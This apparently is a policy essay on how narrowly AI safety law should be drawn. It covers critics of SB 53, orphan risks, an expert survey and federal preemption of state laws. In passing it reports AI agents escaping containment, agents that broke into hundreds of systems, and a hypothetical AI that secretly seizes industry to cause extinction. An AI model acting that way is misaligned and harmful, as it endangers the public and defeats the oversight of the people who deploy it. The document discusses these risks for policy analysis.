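Some critics think that even laws like SB 53 cover too much. Stout argues that the danger usually comes from particular capabilities and who can use them, so policy should target those rather than whole AI systems. He suggests clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, and monitoring by providers for unusual patterns of use. He also thinks identity checks are worth considering for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, like the "know your customer" checks at banks. A vaccine laboratory that proved its identity would get full help with virology, an anonymous user would be refused, and everyone else would notice no difference.

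*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives this some support. It roughly estimates that limiting access to vetted customers cuts the added cyber harm by more than 99%.

Stout also doubts that independent verifiers would be a light alternative to government control. They would need licences, access to company secrets and the power to suspend or revoke certificates, all of which require a regulator. They would also depend on fees from the firms they assess, a conflict of interest he compares to that of credit-rating agencies.

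But Stout's approach still requires testing, because a developer can't restrict access to a dangerous capability until someone discovers that the model has it. Identity checks also can't stop a thief who has copied the weights, or an agent that escapes before the model has any customers. Stout could reply that testing for a few capabilities is much less intrusive than auditing a whole company. That is a fair argument against frequent general audits, but a weaker one against SB 53, which mainly requires developers to write a plan, assess a few severe risks and publish what they find.

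Two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, writing in Breakthrough Journal, object instead to the way people estimate the chance of extinction, though they accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI. They discuss a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, looked for ways AI could wipe out humanity. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. It considered extinction plausible if an AI secretly produced vast quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The critics point out that an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could presumably build more warheads too.

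This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of extinction risk. It is a much weaker objection to a law with a threshold of 50 deaths, since nobody needs a theory of extinction to believe that a cyberattack on hospitals could kill that many people. The essay itself rejects extinction as the standard for AI safety.

The paper also calls "misalignment" incoherent, because people use the word both when a model obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. American statutes largely avoid this problem by listing help with weapons and evasion of control as separate routes to harm.

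Their strongest point is that every high-profile incident occurred in tests designed to push models to their limits, often with safeguards turned off. They compare this to test flights, which reveal faults before an aircraft carries passengers. But governments regulate test flights too, because a prototype can crash into someone's house. Hugging Face, likewise, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The comparison therefore supports interpreting test results calmly, but it also supports regulating how developers contain their tests.

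### What a narrow class leaves out

Other critics would start from the people harmed. A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire proposes that law identify the interests AI can threaten, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and give the organisations involved duties to protect them. Under this approach, a system's effects on people matter much more than its computing power.

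Suppose a lender's AI model overcharges five million borrowers by $300 each per year. Together they lose $1.5 billion a year, more than SB 53's threshold for property damage. SB 53 still wouldn't apply, because the model is probably too small, nobody has used it for a weapon or a cyberattack, and each overcharge is a separate event. Most borrowers would never learn that they had overpaid, and few would sue over $300.

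Defenders of a narrow law can reply that this calls for a better lending law. A banking regulator can inspect the lender's records and order refunds, while an office of cyber and biology specialists would have little to contribute. They can add that almost any software affects somebody's privacy or autonomy, so a general duty to protect these interests would reach thousands of small firms. Both replies are sound reasons to put the rule in lending law and make it specific, but the borrowers still need a rule that works.

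Companies' own choices can also cause risks to be overlooked. Risk scholar Andrew Maynard's paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (The Future of Being Human) compares the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with the documents they publish to comply with laws. He finds four filters that determine which risks tend to stay in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe the risk is, whether anyone can audit the company's work on it, and how much addressing it would weaken the company's competitive position. He calls the risks that these filters remove "orphan risks".

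Persuasion is Maynard's main example. In its first safety framework, in December 2023, OpenAI graded models from low to critical on their ability to change people's beliefs. It dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit a framework about severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, which had no published thresholds. In May 2026 it brought back much the same subject as "harmful manipulation", in a framework written to meet California's and the EU's requirements. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between.

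Legislators apply similar filters. A casualty threshold selects for severity, and cyber and biological risks are easier to test for than manipulation. Supporters of a narrow law would say this is sensible because a duty that nobody can check achieves little. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods for assessing manipulation are exploratory, but it still wrote about the risk in 2023 and again in 2026. A legislature could require developers to publish an assessment of manipulation, as the EU's Code already asks them to, and delay audits and heavy penalties until the methods improve.

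Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the usual account of AI risk at a more basic level. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and worry more about inequality, surveillance, the concentration of power and damage to democracy. They also think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. They would therefore focus more on making society resilient and less on restricting who can have powerful models.

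Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing is convincing, and it applies to much everyday crime. But slow adoption also delays defences, which gives criminals with better models more time to attack. Agents from four developers broke into hundreds of systems in 2026, so part of what Narayanan and Kapoor regarded as speculative has now happened, though it fell far short of catastrophe. Someone who accepts their priorities could still want developers to contain and monitor those agents.

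Gradual harms, which no single incident would mark, are the hardest case for either side. Ball takes them seriously despite his scepticism about regulation. He told 80,000 Hours that AI could take over most mental work, leaving a few people to live on rents while the rest do small services for one another. He compares this to the beginning of farming, which left people shorter and worse fed than hunter-gatherers for a very long time, though that reading of the evidence is disputed.

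Ball nevertheless opposes regulating for it now because nobody understands the problem well enough, and early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. His opponents can answer that waiting carries the same danger, since companies that gain enormous wealth and influence during the delay could block later rules. Both concerns favour reversible measures that produce information. For example, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft Great American AI Act would require employers to give 60 days' notice when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff, with an estimate of how many of the job losses AI accounts for. This wouldn't directly save any jobs, but legislators would learn sooner whether Ball's fear was coming true.

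### A survey of 272 experts

The best evidence on how specialists rank these harms comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

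The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this for both "business as usual" and a world in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

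Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%. With pragmatic efforts, the estimate stayed above 10% for five risks.

| Risk still above 10% | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic efforts | Within cybersecurity, biology or loss of control? |
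|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Largely |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Largely |
| Environmental harm | 12% | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No |
| Power centralisation | 11% | No |

Misalignment fell to 9% in that scenario, below three risks that frontier AI laws don't cover. Advocates of broader regulation can fairly cite this result, because the experts thought catastrophe could also come from sources other than weapons, hacking and rogue models.

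The general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Under business as usual, the 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, so the gap between 9% and 11% in the other scenario probably means little. The estimates may also be too high, because the experts specialise in AI risk, some had volunteered for the survey, and each rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower chances, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these aren't directly comparable because they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

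Another problem with the definition is that a risk that mainly causes financial loss could count as catastrophic far more easily than one that mainly kills people. At the official US value of a statistical life, a million deaths would be worth 142 times the $100 billion threshold for financial loss. The definition also does not require a single incident, so an expert could reasonably have counted losses of just over $20 billion a year for five years. This may help explain the high figures for slow economic and environmental harms. The survey also predates the break-ins of 2026, which might have changed the experts' views about loss of control.

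The percentages should not be added together, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off another, as the researchers noted in a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026).

Supporters of a narrow law have a good answer to the survey, partly from Saeri and colleagues themselves, who write that safeguards inside a model can't resolve the concentration of power or effects on jobs, which belong to competition policy and labour law. They also didn't ask which countermeasures would work, so their ranking of experts' worries doesn't show where a new rule would do the most good. The survey is decent evidence for special rules on dangerous capabilities and weapons, but it doesn't support the claim that other harms need no rules, and it offers little guidance on what those rules should be.

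### How preemption changes the stakes

People who want broader regulation lose little from a narrow federal law if it doesn't preempt state law. If Congress regulates only catastrophic risks, for example, California can still pass a law on manipulative chatbots. But if the federal law also bars states from regulating AI more widely, some harms may not be covered by either federal or state rules.

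The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have barred state laws about model development for three years. This bar was broader than the draft's own duties for developers, which mostly concern catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan's office named two Californian laws that the bar would reach: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. Neither law concerns catastrophes. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the federal transparency report lists a model's intended uses and risk assessments but doesn't mention training data. An author who wanted to know what sort of books a model was trained on could therefore lose the state rule without gaining a federal one.

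Some critics went further. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. This was an exaggeration, because the draft would preserve laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary consumer protection law, and laws about how companies offer and use AI after deployment.

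But the line between development and use is hard to draw. A state could still require a chatbot company to show suicidal users the number of a crisis line. If it required the company to train its model not to encourage self-harm, a court might treat the rule as one about development and strike it down. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned of this, saying technology companies would use the clause in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Informed readers also disagreed about what the draft would do. The Washington Examiner wrote that it wouldn't override the state frontier laws, while the Future of Privacy Forum expected those laws to be the most affected. The Forum's reading fits the wording better, since SB 53 regulates how developers manage risk.

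The draft did have one sensible protection, in that the freeze on state laws wouldn't outlast the main federal duties on developers. Both would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains.

A federal law can preempt state AI laws and still contain a broad set of rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would create "one federal rulebook for AI" that also protects children and creators, according to Biometric Update's *senate republicans press national ai framework to preempt states*. Such a law would leave fewer harms unregulated than a narrow one, but states could no longer correct federal rules that turned out badly.

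### From the June draft to the December bills

Federal proposals have become much less hostile to state law in the past year and a half. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft covered only model development, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the scope further. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the act's bar on "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, and reports that Trahan's November summary would let more protective state laws stand. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three major proposals in early December would override stronger state laws.

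| Proposal | What states could not do | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Enforce most laws restricting AI models and systems | Enforce laws that make AI easier to adopt |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate model development, for three years | Enforce general laws and rules on how companies offer and use AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Put new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate deployers, users and state purchasing |
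| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Govern frontier AI, or suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Enforce child safety laws and some others |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | At most, keep rules weaker than the federal ones | Enforce stronger rules |

In June, companies would have accepted disclosure duties and an audit every six months in exchange for exemption from some state laws. The December proposals would let the government block dangerous models and would not exempt companies from state laws. Leaving those laws in place helps people who want further rules for other harms, but it may lose votes. Only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican backer so far, and negotiators who need more Republican support may restore preemption.

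Anthropic's draft shows how a narrow law can cause the lock-in that worries Ball. As Hashim describes it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. States couldn't set those standards either, because the draft would also override their frontier laws, so any improvement would need a new act of Congress. Anthropic has since called the draft's preemption language "not precise enough".

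Industry's best argument for a single national law is that state rules can contradict one another. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a December debate in which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. States might also define AI products differently, and small firms might leave states where compliance costs too much.

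Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that courts can already set aside a state rule that directly conflicts with a federal one. He wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give states less reason to add their own. His reply is a good answer for conflicts between state and federal law, but it doesn't help a company caught between two states' laws unless Congress has legislated on the same subject.

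Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks, which cross state borders, and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia's division fits the frontier AI laws well, but would give industry little of what it wants. The catastrophic risk laws of California, New York and Illinois are already so similar that a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's longer limit too. The contradictions Schruers described come from laws about everyday harms. To remove them, a federal law that covered only catastrophes would have to override those laws without replacing them.

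### Matching the override to the definition

A legislature that wants both a narrow federal law and some national uniformity can limit preemption to the subject it has regulated. The clause could read: "This Act displaces a state law only where that law puts a duty on a covered developer concerning a material risk, and a federal duty concerning the same risk is in force." California's training-data law and a state rule on manipulative chatbots would survive. State requirements to report on the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons would be displaced once the federal requirements took effect.

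The July FRONTIER Act leaves it unclear whether states could still require audits for other risks. Suppose a state required developers to hire an outside auditor to check their models for racial bias. The federal audits concern catastrophic risk, but the bill's bar on new duties covers third-party auditing without that limit. A judge could strike down the state law as an audit requirement or uphold it as a discrimination law. Adding "concerning catastrophic risk" after "third-party auditing" would settle the question.

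Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states exceed it, as the coalition requested in its letter and as the December proposals would do. Courts would then have to decide which state laws are stronger. If federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, and a state requires one within 24 hours but only when someone is hurt, the state rule has a shorter deadline but covers fewer events. The simplest solution is to compare the rules duty by duty, so that the developer follows the state deadline when someone is hurt and the federal one otherwise.

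If Congress ties preemption to the definition of material risk, developers will have reason to argue for both narrow and broad readings of it. A company facing a federal penalty would say that a gang's 1,000 small break-ins are not a material risk, so it had no duty to assess them, while a company facing a state penalty for the same kind of break-ins would say that they are, so federal law displaces the state's. An agency could prevent this by publishing a list of covered risks and applying both the federal duty and preemption only to those risks. The public would then lose a state rule only where a federal rule replaced it.
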